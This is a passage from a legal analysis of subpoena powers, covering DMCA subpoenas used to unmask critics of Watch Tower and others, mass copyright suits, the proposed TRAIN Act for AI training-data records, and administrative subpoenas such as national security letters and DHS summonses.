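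The Watch Tower Bible and Tract Society, which publishes for the Jehovah's Witnesses, has used the procedure on a much larger scale. Levy, a lawyer for one of the people it targeted, reports in *Watch Tower's misuse of copyright to suppress criticism* that it served about 72 subpoenas between 2017 and early 2022 to identify people who had posted its texts and videos. Levy found that Watch Tower had never used a name obtained this way to file an infringement suit. Most targets seem to have given in once it contacted them. Jehovah's Witnesses may shun a member whom the organization labels an apostate, so a critic who is identified can lose family and friends even if Watch Tower never sues.

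Levy's account omits some contrary evidence. He writes that Watch Tower loses when it has to litigate a subpoena, but in May 2020 Judge Cathy Seibel upheld one against a man who had posted five complete recordings of sermons without comment. TorrentFreak's *Watch Tower DMCA Subpoena Row Settled After Judge Hands Out Vulgarity Warning* (2020) reports that she accepted Watch Tower's explanation that most of the infringers it had identified lived abroad and that it had been preparing a suit against one in the United States.

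The critics who won had usually added something of their own. A former member using the name Kevin McFree made a satirical video with Lego figures that included clips from Watch Tower's films. A judge found that this was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission, and quashed the subpoena in January 2022, three and a half years after the case began. Watch Tower had meanwhile sued McFree directly (Goldman 2022, *Court Quashes 512(h) Subpoena Submitted to YouTube*), but it later dropped that suit.

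A court could have tested Watch Tower's stated reason for wanting the name by restricting how Watch Tower could use it. In 2026 a judge imposed such a restriction on Shueisha, the manga publisher that had sought a website operator's name from Cloudflare. Shueisha may not use the name in foreign lawsuits, and must destroy the information if it does not sue in the United States before the legal deadline, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Subpoenas Can't Be Used for Foreign Piracy Lawsuits, Court Rules*. But such a restriction would not stop an organization from recognizing and shunning a critic as soon as it learned his name.

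### What judges ask before unmasking a speaker

State courts worked out the main tests in defamation cases, where a company or politician wanted to identify an anonymous critic. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a software company sought the names of people who had criticized it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court set out these steps:

1. The plaintiff must try to notify the speaker, for instance by posting on the same message board, and allow time for a reply.
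2. It must identify the exact statements it is complaining about.
3. It must state a valid legal claim and offer evidence for each element of it.
4. The judge then weighs the strength of that case and the need for the name against the speaker's right to anonymity.

Delaware's highest court simplified this test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), where a town councilman wanted to identify someone who had insulted him online. The court kept the notice requirement and required the plaintiff to have enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case that is too weak for trial. The plaintiff does not have to prove anything that depends on knowing who the speaker is. The court dropped the final weighing because it thought the evidence requirement already protected speakers.

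Chhabria's test in the Twitter case is closer to *Dendrite*. The court notifies the speaker and lets him respond anonymously. The copyright owner must then present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to support the claim if nobody rebuts it, and must show that the use was not fair as part of that case. Finally, the judge compares the harm to each side. Bayside failed the last two steps. It offered no evidence that the tweets could hurt the market for its photographs, and its interest in MoneyBags's name was too doubtful to outweigh the risk of retaliation.

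Bayside had argued that the copyright statute did not allow any of this, since it requires providers to disclose names promptly. Chhabria answered that Congress had made these subpoenas subject to Rule 45, under which a judge must quash a demand for "privileged or other protected matter", a category that can include anonymous speech.

Judges still disagree about whether copyright cases need the final weighing. In 2020 another judge in the same district thought the fair use rules already balanced copyright against free speech. She was reviewing a Watch Tower subpoena to Reddit over an advertisement and a chart posted by a user called Darkspilver. A magistrate judge had used the weighing to reach a compromise, ordering Reddit to identify the user over the chart, but only to the lawyers in the case, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *In re DMCA Subpoena to Reddit, Inc* (2020). The reviewing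 judge quashed the whole subpoena on fair use grounds. Chhabria objects to relying on fair use alone, giving the example of a blogger who has written hundreds of posts attacking a politician and uses one of the politician's own photographs in one post. That use may infringe, but unmasking the blogger would also expose the author of all the other posts.

In a New York dispute, Watch Tower sought the identity of a lifelong Jehovah's Witness who had put an archive of its publications online, with tools for tracking how its language had changed. In a second subpoena, to Google, it asked who had posted a link to a machine translation of a single pamphlet. Google had disabled the link months earlier, and the target learned of the subpoena from a YouTube video, according to his lawyers' *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Quash Subpoena* (2026). New York's federal courts judge such subpoenas by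 a five-part test from music piracy cases: the strength of the claim, how specific the request is, whether the copyright owner could find the name another way, how much it needs the name, and the target's expectation of privacy.

In July 2026 a judge allowed the subpoena over the archive. He was not persuaded that publishing the full texts was a fair use, partly because the analytical tools kept working after the archive went offline. Goldman, in *Court Greenlights Jehovah's Witnesses' Unmasking of Online Critic*, objects that the judge made the expectation of privacy depend on the copyright claim and ignored the wider use of copyright against religious critics. The judge may well have been right about copyright, but under Chhabria's test the threat of shunning would have counted separately and might have outweighed a claim over works that Watch Tower lets people read for free.

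None of these tests applies until someone asks a judge to intervene.

### Why the penalty for false claims deters little

Section 512(f), which imposes damages and legal fees for knowingly false claims of infringement, is poorly suited to subpoenas that identify anonymous critics. It compensates people for harm that results when a provider relies on the false claim "in removing or disabling access to" their material, but it does not mention disclosing their names. A critic who loses his job or family after a subpoena identifies him may have no claim under section 512(f) for that loss.

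Even for takedowns, the penalty is hard to collect because a plaintiff must show what the sender knew. In September 2023, a public access television station had YouTube remove 15 clips of city meetings posted by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts. YouTube also disabled the group's account days before a local election. Channel 781 sued and lost in 2026. According to EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026), the judge looked at what the station actually believed, a standard that requires too little of people who send notices. EFF represented the journalists and plans to appeal. Its criticism is plausible, since a sender who thinks only briefly about fair use is less likely to be held liable under this standard than one who investigates and learns that the claim is weak.

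The penalty also doesn't cover some outright falsehoods. In a dispute over a washing machine schematic, a court held that section 512(f) applies to false claims of infringement but not to false claims of ownership. A false claim of ownership could still be perjury, but *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (Goldman, 2025) says that prosecutors have never brought such a case.

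Suing is also slow. Heather Shaffer filed a section 512(f) claim over takedowns of her videos in November 2023 and got a trial in July 2025, according to Judge Karas's *Order & Opinion*. She lost, though the judge called the case close. Nearly every other plaintiff has lost too, according to *In 512(f), the "F" Stands for "Futility"* (Goldman, 2025). But *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2024) collects several rulings for plaintiffs, including one for the game company Bungie against a man who had posed as its employee and sent 96 false notices. Section 512(f) can therefore work against blatant fraud, but it is little help against a real copyright owner with a bad argument or a hidden motive.

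### How much these cases prove

Advocates and opposing lawyers collected most of these examples, and they had no reason to look for subpoenas that correctly identified a pirate. Two wrongly named people would be a tiny share of the RIAA's 1,600 or more subpoenas. But the count of two includes only mistakes that became public, and an innocent person who paid a settlement would be missing from it. Court records are not much more complete because, as Goldman observes, these subpoenas rarely lead to a written opinion.

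Nobody knows how often copyright subpoenas name the wrong person or serve a hidden purpose. Researchers have studied takedown notices much more closely than subpoenas. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) describes the two main projects, a 2006 study by Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter and a 2016 report by Urban, Brianna Schofield and Joe Karaganis. These projects don't give an error rate for subpoenas, because far fewer people send subpoenas than takedown notices, and they send them for different reasons.

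Contested cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Judges quashed Watch Tower's subpoenas over McFree's video and Darkspilver's posts but upheld those over the sermons and the archive. This even split suggests that some of Watch Tower's claims had merit, and that many of the targets who gave in might have won with a lawyer.

### Mass lawsuits against unnamed defendants

The Verizon and Charter rulings pushed the music industry into suing unnamed defendants, but it still settled most disputes outside court. The Tech (2007), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the RIAA offered accused students a settlement before suing and a more expensive one after it had learned their names. A later article in the paper, reprinted on the blog Recording Industry vs People (2008), said that all the accused MIT students had paid and none was known to have gone to court.

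Strike 3 Holdings, the adult film producer whose requests for names appear in earlier court rulings, now brings most of these suits. TorrentFreak's *Strike 3 Filed a Record Number of Piracy Lawsuits This Year* (2022) counts 2,788 filed in 2022. The company filed 3,932 in 2024 and 4,088 in 2025, for a total of more than 20,000 since 2017, according to TorrentFreak's *Strike 3's Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025* (2025). Its suits account for more than half of all recent copyright suits in the United States. Russell Firm's *Strike 3 Holdings Files Over 100 New Copyright Infringement Suits Nationwide* (2026) reports that the company filed over 100 more in three days in April 2026.

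Lawsuits cost much more per name than subpoenas. Capstone, the film company in the Cox case, could seek 29 names with one subpoena for a $52 court fee, or less than $2 a name. Filing 29 separate suits at $405 each would cost $11,745. The fees for Strike 3's 4,088 suits in 2025 come to about $1.7 million. Legal experts think the company may collect far more than that in settlements, $20 million to $30 million a year, according to a Guardian analysis cited in WDEF's *Porn Company Files Thousands Of Lawsuits Against Its Own Viewers*. TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker* (2025) reports that most other copyright owners gave up these suits as some judges became reluctant to take them and a court ruled that an internet address alone was not enough evidence.

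Judges also gained control over how subscribers' names are disclosed. EFF's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2024) lists conditions they have set: the provider may release only a name and address, the subscriber gets time to object, or the court sees the name before the copyright owner does. These conditions would have helped Sarah Ward and the MIT student. But judges at this stage do not test how strong the accusation is, and EFF says that a plaintiff can drop its claims against anyone who fights back.

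Defendants therefore still face pressure to settle. By the end of 2025, 68% of the suits Strike 3 had filed that year were closed, typically after a confidential payment of several thousand dollars. Defending a case costs more than settling, and the subject is embarrassing. A defendant who resists can win, though one retired police officer had to hire a lawyer and countersue to do so. He recovered $47,777 in legal fees and costs from Strike 3, according to TorrentFreak's *'Copyright Troll' Has Already Filed Over 1,000 Piracy Lawsuits This Year*.

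The appeals court rulings did not entirely close the clerk's route either. Film companies began using it against internet providers again, and many clerks signed subpoenas that together covered hundreds and perhaps thousands of subscribers, according to TorrentFreak's *Cox to Appeals Court*. This continued until Cox objected in Hawaii. A clerk can't easily apply a limit that depends on what a provider does from the paperwork, so the limit works only when a provider or customer raises it.

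In July 2025 Strike 3 used its tracking method in a lawsuit against Meta, seeking up to $359 million. It alleged that Meta had pirated 2,396 of Strike 3's films to train AI models. Meta replied that employees, contractors or visitors might have used Meta's network to download them for personal use. Individual subscribers make a similar argument when they say someone else used their Wi-Fi, but few can afford to argue it in court.

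## The TRAIN Act: a clerk-issued subpoena for AI training records

Strike 3 could sue Meta because Strike 3's tracking method had recorded downloads from Meta's network. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books seldom has evidence like that. U.S. Congress' *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), a bill called the TRAIN Act, would let her demand such evidence from the developer with a subpoena that a court clerk has to sign. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the bill as S. 2455 in July 2025. Representatives Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the same text in the House as H.R. 7209 in January 2026.

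The lead sponsor's one-page summary, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2025), describes the procedure as modeled on the one for internet piracy, which is section 512(h). But a provider that receives a section 512(h) subpoena gives up a customer's name, while an AI developer would have to give up records of its own conduct to someone who may then sue it.

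### What the bill provides

Any owner of an exclusive right under a copyright, or anyone authorized to act for the owner, may make the request. Beneficial owners also qualify, such as an author who has transferred the copyright to a publisher in exchange for royalties. The owner need not have registered the work with the Copyright Office.

The subpoena can go to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a generative AI model and helps choose or use its training data. That includes companies that retrain someone else's model, as well as state agencies, but not noncommercial end users. The version introduced in the previous U.S. Congress also covered companies that merely deploy a model, though such companies would rarely have had training records to produce.

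The requester files a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration. She must swear that she has a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained the model on at least part of one of her works, that she wants the records to find out whether it did, and that she will use them only to protect her rights. Because the standard is subjective, her belief must be honest but need not be reasonable. A novelist who assumes that a large developer copied most of the public web would probably qualify. Chen, a law student who analyzed the bill, thinks a requester would still have to do some informal investigation first, but the bill's text doesn't require it.

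As under section 512(h), the clerk must sign the subpoena if the paperwork is in order. The developer must then "expeditiously" disclose copies of the requester's works that it used for training, or "records sufficient to identify with certainty" those works. The duty extends to any portion of a work. The developer must produce whichever of the two the subpoena requests, so the requester seems to choose between them.

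A requester may not use the subpoena to identify other people's works. The declaration she must make is worded more loosely. It states her purpose as obtaining the training material used for the model, without saying whose. A requester might try to exploit that, but the developer would have the better argument, because the limit is explicit and Welch's office describes the bill the same way.

The confidentiality clause is badly drafted. It bars the requester from disclosing what she receives to any other person "without proper authorization or consent", but does not specify whose consent counts. Read literally, it would stop her from showing the records to her own lawyer or to the judge in the infringement suit that the bill is supposed to make possible.

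A developer that fails to comply with the subpoena faces a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court will assume it copied the work unless it proves otherwise. *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*, an article from the law firm AGG, calls the bill's teeth "quite dull" because copying is not the same as infringement and the developer can still argue fair use. That criticism is right about the presumption. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors over the training of the Claude models, Anthropic's main defense was fair use, so a presumption of copying would not have hurt it much. But the bill also adopts the ordinary remedies for disobeying a federal subpoena, including contempt of court. A developer could argue that the presumption replaces those remedies, since they apply only "unless otherwise provided".

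A court may sanction someone who requests a subpoena in bad faith. The bill uses the sanctions procedure in Rule 11(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure but omits the duty in Rule 11(b) to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. Rule 11(c) also lets a person avoid a sanctions motion by withdrawing the disputed paper within 21 days. A rival company fishing for information could therefore withdraw its request when challenged and pay nothing.

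| | Section 512(h) | TRAIN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | Copyright owner or agent | Owner of an exclusive right, or agent |
| Who must answer? | Provider that stores, caches or links to the infringing material | Developer that chooses or uses a generative model's training data |
| What must the requester show? | A notice identifying the work and the infringing material, plus a sworn purpose | A sworn honest belief that the developer trained on part of one work, plus a sworn purpose |
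| What does the requester get? | The alleged infringer's identity | Copies or records of the requester's own works in the training data |
| Who checks first? | A clerk, for form only | A clerk, for form only |
| How fast? | "Expeditiously" | "Expeditiously" |
| Who may object? | The provider, and the customer if he finds out in time | The developer; the bill gives its data suppliers no notice |
| What may the recipient do? | Protect copyright | Protect the owner's rights, and keep the records confidential |
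| What does refusal cost? | A court order, then contempt | A presumption of copying, and probably contempt |
| What does misuse cost? | Damages for some false claims, and court sanctions | Sanctions for a bad-faith request; no stated penalty for breaking confidence |

The bill's most important omission is the infringement notice. Under section 512(h), the notice ties each request to particular material in a particular place, and the appeals courts used it to limit the subpoena power. A novelist can't write such a notice because she doesn't know what is in the dataset, but she could offer some evidence, such as a passage of her book that the model reproduced or the book's listing in a pirate library that the developer is known to have used.

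Like section 512(h), the bill borrows Rule 45, which partly fills the gaps on deadlines, costs and secrets. A developer normally has up to 14 days to object in writing. If it objects, the requester must ask a judge to order compliance. The judge must protect anyone who is not a party to a lawsuit from significant expense, must quash a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and may set conditions to protect trade secrets. The bill does not add to these protections or set in advance how the cost of a search is divided.

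That works reasonably well for a developer with lawyers but less well for the novelist, because a short letter of objection would turn her clerk-issued subpoena into a contested motion. The bill also doesn't specify whether a developer that objects has "failed to comply". A court would probably hold that it hasn't, since Rule 45 allows objections.

### One novelist, and then a hundred thousand

Suppose a novelist subpoenas a developer about one of her novels, and the developer trained its model on 5 billion web pages. Those pages include a pirated scan of the whole book, a sample chapter on a bookseller's site, reviews that quote a few sentences, and fan fiction about its characters. The bill covers any portion of a work, so the reviews count. The fan fiction may borrow her characters without repeating her sentences, and no search can settle whether that makes it a copy.

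The developer could start by breaking the novel into its 89,988 overlapping runs of 13 words and looking for pages that contain the same runs. If the scan has one wrong word in every hundred, it will still share about 88% of the runs, so it is easy to find. A review that quotes 50 consecutive words shares 38 runs, and a translation shares none. Loosening the test would catch more altered copies but also more unrelated pages. Even a test that wrongly flags only one page in a million would flag 5,000 pages out of 5 billion, and someone would have to check them.

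"Certainty" could mean that the records the developer hands over must leave no doubt about which work they concern. For the pirated scan, a web address and the matching text would be enough. The word could also mean that the developer must account for every copy, which no search can do, since failing to find an altered copy doesn't prove that none exists. Courts would probably prefer the first reading, but the bill provides no form of answer for a developer that searched competently and found nothing.

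It also doesn't require the novelist to supply anything to search with. The software industry group BSA raised a similar problem with AB 412, a California bill that would let copyright owners put the same question directly to developers. BSA's *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible Question* (2026) points out that a copyright registration number identifies a title and an author but doesn't provide a text that a computer can compare with a dataset. The novelist could solve this by sending the text, or a digital fingerprint computed from it if she doesn't want to give the developer another copy.

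The developer may no longer have the data. BSA says that companies routinely clean, replace and rebuild datasets, and that privacy law encourages them to delete personal information. BSA also objects that companies keep training text as "tokenized representations", meaning text converted into numbered fragments. This objection is weaker, because a developer can usually convert the fragments back into words.

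A subpoena reaches only records that the recipient has or controls, so deleted data is a problem. The bill's text contains no record-keeping duty, although the head of the music publishers' association praised it for "instituting precise record-keeping standards", according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators from Unauthorized AI Training* (2025), and Chen also expects it to impose such standards. If a court accepts "we deleted it" as compliance, developers will have an incentive to delete their records early. If the court doesn't, the presumption will penalize developers that deleted data for good reasons.

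A developer might also hold a copy of the novel that it never used for training. According to *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept some of them only for possible future use. The judge in *Bartz* found that training was fair use but refused to excuse the pirated library. The TRAIN Act covers only works "used to train" a model, so it would not cover the unused copies. It also doesn't require a developer to disclose how it acquired a book, which mattered a great deal in *Bartz*.

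Suppose that 100,000 authors send the same request. This is plausible because agents may file for owners, and ASCAP, a songwriters' society that supports the bill, has more than a million members. The record industry's use of section 512(h) subpoenas grew just as suddenly in 2003.

Computers can handle this volume fairly well, since one pass through the dataset can look for all 100,000 novels at once, but staff would struggle to keep up. If they need two hours per request to check ownership, review doubtful matches and prepare a reply, the work comes to 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. A judge deciding whether one subpoena is an undue burden might see only a two-hour task. The bill also sets no limit on repeat requests.

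AB 412 handles volume better. The June 2026 version generally limits an owner to one request per model each quarter. It requires developers to provide a request form on their websites and reply within 30 days. It covers registered works and some older sound recordings, and it specifies matching that tolerates changes such as cropping or excerpting. An owner who gets no answer can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and each late day counts as a separate violation. But one request may still list hundreds of thousands of works, as BSA complains. BSA's point about registration numbers also still applies, since the owner may refuse to send a copy in a form suitable for training.

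### The case for the bill and the case against it

Supporters argue that creators cannot enforce a right if they cannot find out that someone may have violated it. Welch's office says that few AI companies disclose how they trained their models and that small creators suffer most. Without the bill, a novelist would have to find a lawyer, file a suit and survive a motion to dismiss just to learn whether she has a claim. The head of the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses publishers' works, said in a statement released by Representative Madeleine Dean's office that the bill would provide this information without an infringement suit. Chen adds that copyright owners with proof could bargain for licenses, perhaps through collective organizations.

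EFF (2026) disputes the premise in a letter opposing AB 412. It counted more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States and argued that uncertainty about training data had not kept owners out of court. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that owners filed eight more that month. These figures show that some owners can sue, but they don't include the owners who couldn't afford to, who are the people the bill is meant for.

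A better objection is that the subpoena would give a small creator only the training records. Senator Welch says creators "should get compensated" if a developer trained on their work, but the bill gives nobody a right to payment. A novelist would still have to sue and overcome a fair use defense. Proof of training is most useful to organizations that can threaten a suit over thousands of works.

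Developers fear that disclosure would expose their secrets. The California analysis calls training data the "veritable secret sauce" of AI systems. One novelist's records would reveal very little, but a publisher or collecting society with a million works could learn much more, including which sources a developer relied on and how it filtered them. Supporters can answer that each owner sees only records about its own works and must keep them confidential. That answer would be more convincing if the bill penalized breaches of confidentiality and barred media companies with their own AI products from passing the records to their engineers.

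Another complaint is the burden of complying. BSA warns that AB 412 would reach hospitals and manufacturers that adapt a model they didn't build, and the TRAIN Act has a similarly broad definition of a developer. The burden on a hospital would be smaller than this suggests. It would have to answer for the data it used itself, as BSA acknowledges about AB 412, and not for the web pages used to train the original model. Small developers with poor records would find it harder to comply.

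Critics also worry about pressure to settle. An owner who registered a work in time can normally claim at least $750 for each work infringed without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A list of 100,000 matching works would support a demand for at least $75 million. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that Chamber of Progress, a tech industry coalition, has asked President Trump to oppose large classes of plaintiffs and "heavily compounded" damages. Supporters can fairly respond that this pressure comes from the damages rules, and that a developer shouldn't be safer because nobody knows what it copied. Large developers can also afford to fight, unlike most of the people Strike 3 sues, but a two-person company might settle to avoid a lawsuit.

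Chamber of Progress' copyright policy director argued in *TRAIN Act Could Derail AI Innovation* (2024) against adopting new rules yet for "what may prove perfectly legal conduct". But *Bartz* shows why copyright owners need facts even if training is lawful, since the outcome depended on whether Anthropic had bought or pirated its copies.

### Other ways to learn what is in the training data

Litigation produces the most detailed answers. In 2024 OpenAI agreed with a group of authors to let their lawyers and experts inspect its training data in a secure room at its offices, on a computer without internet access. A judge can enforce such an arrangement, and the people who see the data have signed confidentiality agreements. The work is slow. Lawyers for The New York Times told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data, and that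 OpenAI engineers had then accidentally erased some of the results. OpenAI disputed their account. Two years later the court was still considering whether to decide the combined cases without a trial, according to *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs* (Harfield, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, even if no one requests it. The European Commission's 2025 template requires them to name the main public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. The novelist could learn for free that a developer had scraped a pirate site, but not whether it had taken the page with her book. The summary is more useful alongside the EU copyright rule that AGG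 describes, which lets owners reserve their works from data mining, because an owner who has posted a reservation on her own site could check whether that site is on the list.

California's law provides less. Since January 1, 2026, section 3111 of its Civil Code has required developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material or are entirely in the public domain. Dean's office was therefore wrong to claim that month that nothing in the law requires AI companies to share how they train their models. Still, when a company that trained on billions of web pages discloses that its data includes copyrighted material, novelists learn almost nothing about whether their books were used.

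Copyright holders could check published summaries before seeking a subpoena. If a novelist found a pirate site on a developer's list, and her book on that site, she would have a concrete reason for her request. The TRAIN Act doesn't require this check.

Senator Schiff, one of the TRAIN Act's sponsors, has also introduced the CLEAR Act, which would require companies to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, according to his office's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators' Work* (2026). IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that companies would have to give notice 30 days before a commercial release, and that copyright owners could sue over a missing notice. Creators would not first need to suspect that their work had been used, but developers would have to identify the copyrighted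 works among billions of pages. EFF's objection to AB 412 applies more strongly here, because the Copyright Office has no reliable way to search for works in bulk and many web pages carry no ownership information.

### Where the bill stands

The TRAIN Act has not become law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both versions as "Introduced" in August 2026. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still described the bill as a proposal on November 26. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes one first. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill, as Welch did after the original 2024 bill lapsed.

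The White House may resist a new version. In its March 2026 policy framework, it said that training on copyrighted material is lawful and urged Congress not to influence how courts resolve the question. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defense. Chen sees a risk of a veto and cites a December 2025 executive order against cumbersome regulation, though the passage Chen quotes is aimed mainly at state laws. The bill's sponsors could reasonably respond to the framework that a presumption of copying leaves fair use for the courts to decide.

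## Subpoenas that agencies and lawyers sign themselves

Under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner's demand would at least have to go through a court clerk. Many government agencies can issue subpoenas without a signature from anyone outside the agency. In a 2002 study, the Justice Department counted about 335 federal powers to issue administrative subpoenas, and state attorneys general have similar powers under state consumer protection laws. Once a lawsuit is under way, private lawyers can sign subpoenas too.

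### Comply, or wait for a judge

A statute gives an agency its power and names the subject it may investigate and the records it may demand. An official then writes, signs and sends the demand, which a judge sees only if the recipient resists. The recipient can hand over the records, negotiate for a narrower request or refuse. Refusing usually carries no penalty by itself. The agency has to ask a court to order compliance, and the recipient risks contempt only by defying that order.

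Judges apply a lenient test when such a case reaches them. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had told salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A court should enforce the demand if the subject is within the agency's authority, the wording is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant.

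In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Internal Revenue Service suspected a laundry company of fraud and wanted to reopen its old tax returns. The Supreme Court held that a judge could enforce the agency's summons without probable cause if the agency had a legitimate purpose, sought records that might be relevant to that purpose and that it did not already have, and followed its own procedures. The Court also barred judges from enforcing a summons sent to harass someone or pressure them in another dispute, but the recipient has to prove the bad motive, usually without seeing the agency's files. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that has fought donor disclosure in the Supreme Court, observes that courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency subpoena and almost never block one before the agency tries to enforce it.

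### National security letters

The FBI uses national security letters to demand telephone, internet, bank and credit records in terrorism and espionage investigations. No judge approves the letters, and most have forbidden the recipient to mention them. Until 2001 the FBI needed specific facts connecting the target to a foreign power. The Patriot Act required only that the records be relevant to an authorized investigation, and let the heads of all 56 field offices sign the letters.

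The number of requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to 39,346 in 2003 and 56,507 in 2004, according to a March 2007 report by the Justice Department's inspector general. (One letter can contain several requests.) These figures were too low because the FBI's database was incomplete. The inspector general's staff examined 293 letters in 77 case files and found 22 possible violations of law or policy that the FBI had not reported, spread over 17 of the files (22%).

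The inspector general also found that FBI staff had skipped the letters in at least 739 cases. They instead sent three telephone companies "exigent letters", which claimed an emergency and often promised a subpoena that nobody had requested. The companies complied with these letters, which covered about 3,000 telephone numbers. The inspector general blamed carelessness, confusion and poor training, and found no criminal misconduct. The sample was too small to give a reliable error rate for the whole program, but it is better evidence than the list of copyright mistakes that advocates compiled, because the auditor had access to the files. Without the audit, which Congress had ordered, the gag orders would have kept most of this hidden.

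In 2004 the FBI sent Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, a national security letter that demanded records and barred him from discussing it. He sued anonymously. The FBI dropped its demand in 2006 but kept the gag, and Merrill could not identify himself publicly until 2010. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled in his case that if a recipient objects to a gag, the government must go to court and justify it. Congress wrote that procedure into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which also required the FBI to review gags periodically and banned the use of the letters for bulk collection. Another appeals court upheld the revised gag rules in 2017. These reforms made secrecy harder to maintain, but an FBI official can still demand the records without asking a judge.

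### Customs summonses for the names of critics

A provision of the Tariff Act of 1930, 19 U.S.C. § 1509, lets customs officials summon records to work out what an importer owes. In March 2017, U.S. Customs and Border Protection used it to ask Twitter who ran @ALT_USCIS, an anonymous account critical of the government's immigration policy. Twitter sued on April 6, and the agency withdrew the summons the next day. In November, the homeland security inspector general reported that the internal affairs office behind the summons may have exceeded its authority, and had not consistently followed the agency's rules in other cases.

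In March 2022 Senator Ron Wyden disclosed another misuse, in which investigators at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had obtained about six million records of money transfers with eight customs summonses. The number of subpoenas is therefore a poor measure of how many people they affect.

Since early 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used section 1509 and other subpoena powers against people who criticize or monitor immigration enforcement. According to a New York Times report summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, DHS sent hundreds of administrative subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, Discord and other companies in the few months to February 2026. It wanted details of anonymous accounts that had criticized ICE or posted its agents' locations. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the requests.

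A man emailed an ICE attorney asking him to "[a]pply principles of common sense and decency" to an immigrant's case. Within hours, DHS sent Google a subpoena for the man's data, and federal agents later came to his home, according to EFF. DHS also asked Meta to identify the people behind six Southern California accounts that documented immigration raids. One account, @LBProtest, had reposted a video of a Border Patrol agent working in public. The account's operator had ten days to find a lawyer and go to court, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *DHS Withdraws Subpoena Seeking to Unmask Instagram Users*.

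The government had a better reason to be interested in some targets. An X user called "podslurp" had posted address information about an ICE officer, though it was already public. The government can legitimately investigate threats against officers, but such threats have nothing to do with import duties.

EFF's published list of the DHS demands it knows about has 15 entries, seven of them under section 1509. DHS withdrew the demand in nine entries and some of the subpoenas in a tenth. Companies disclosed the data in three, and two were unresolved. The list includes no final ruling on whether any of the demands was lawful. EFF says no court has upheld the use of section 1509 for this purpose.

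Withdrawals explain much of this. Federal courts can decide only live disputes, so once the agency withdraws a subpoena, the court has nothing left to quash. The target keeps his anonymity, but the court sets no precedent, and DHS can send the same form to another company the next day. The man who had emailed ICE went to court on February 2, 2026, and DHS withdrew its subpoena three days later. His lawyers said that this was the fifth such case they knew of, and that DHS had not ruled out other outstanding demands for his data.

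A target might avoid this by suing over the practice itself and showing that it is likely to continue, but that requires a much larger case than a motion to quash one subpoena. Even after a successful challenge, the government may just switch to another kind of demand. After DHS withdrew its summonses for podslurp and another user, prosecutors replaced them with grand jury subpoenas, which are at least part of a criminal investigation but also need no judge's approval in advance.

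The public record probably overstates how often people resist these subpoenas, because users who never hear of one cannot challenge it. T-Mobile disclosed data about the Minnesota journalist Georgia Fort and others on April 12, 2026, the date of the summons. Nobody outside the government knows how many similar demands companies have answered without objecting, and EFF has sued DHS for records that would show the total.

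### First Choice: when the harm begins

New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers in 2023, after setting up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force" and issuing a consumer alert about pregnancy centers. He wanted the donors' details so his staff could ask a sample of donors whether they had mistakenly thought the centers provided abortions, according to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026).

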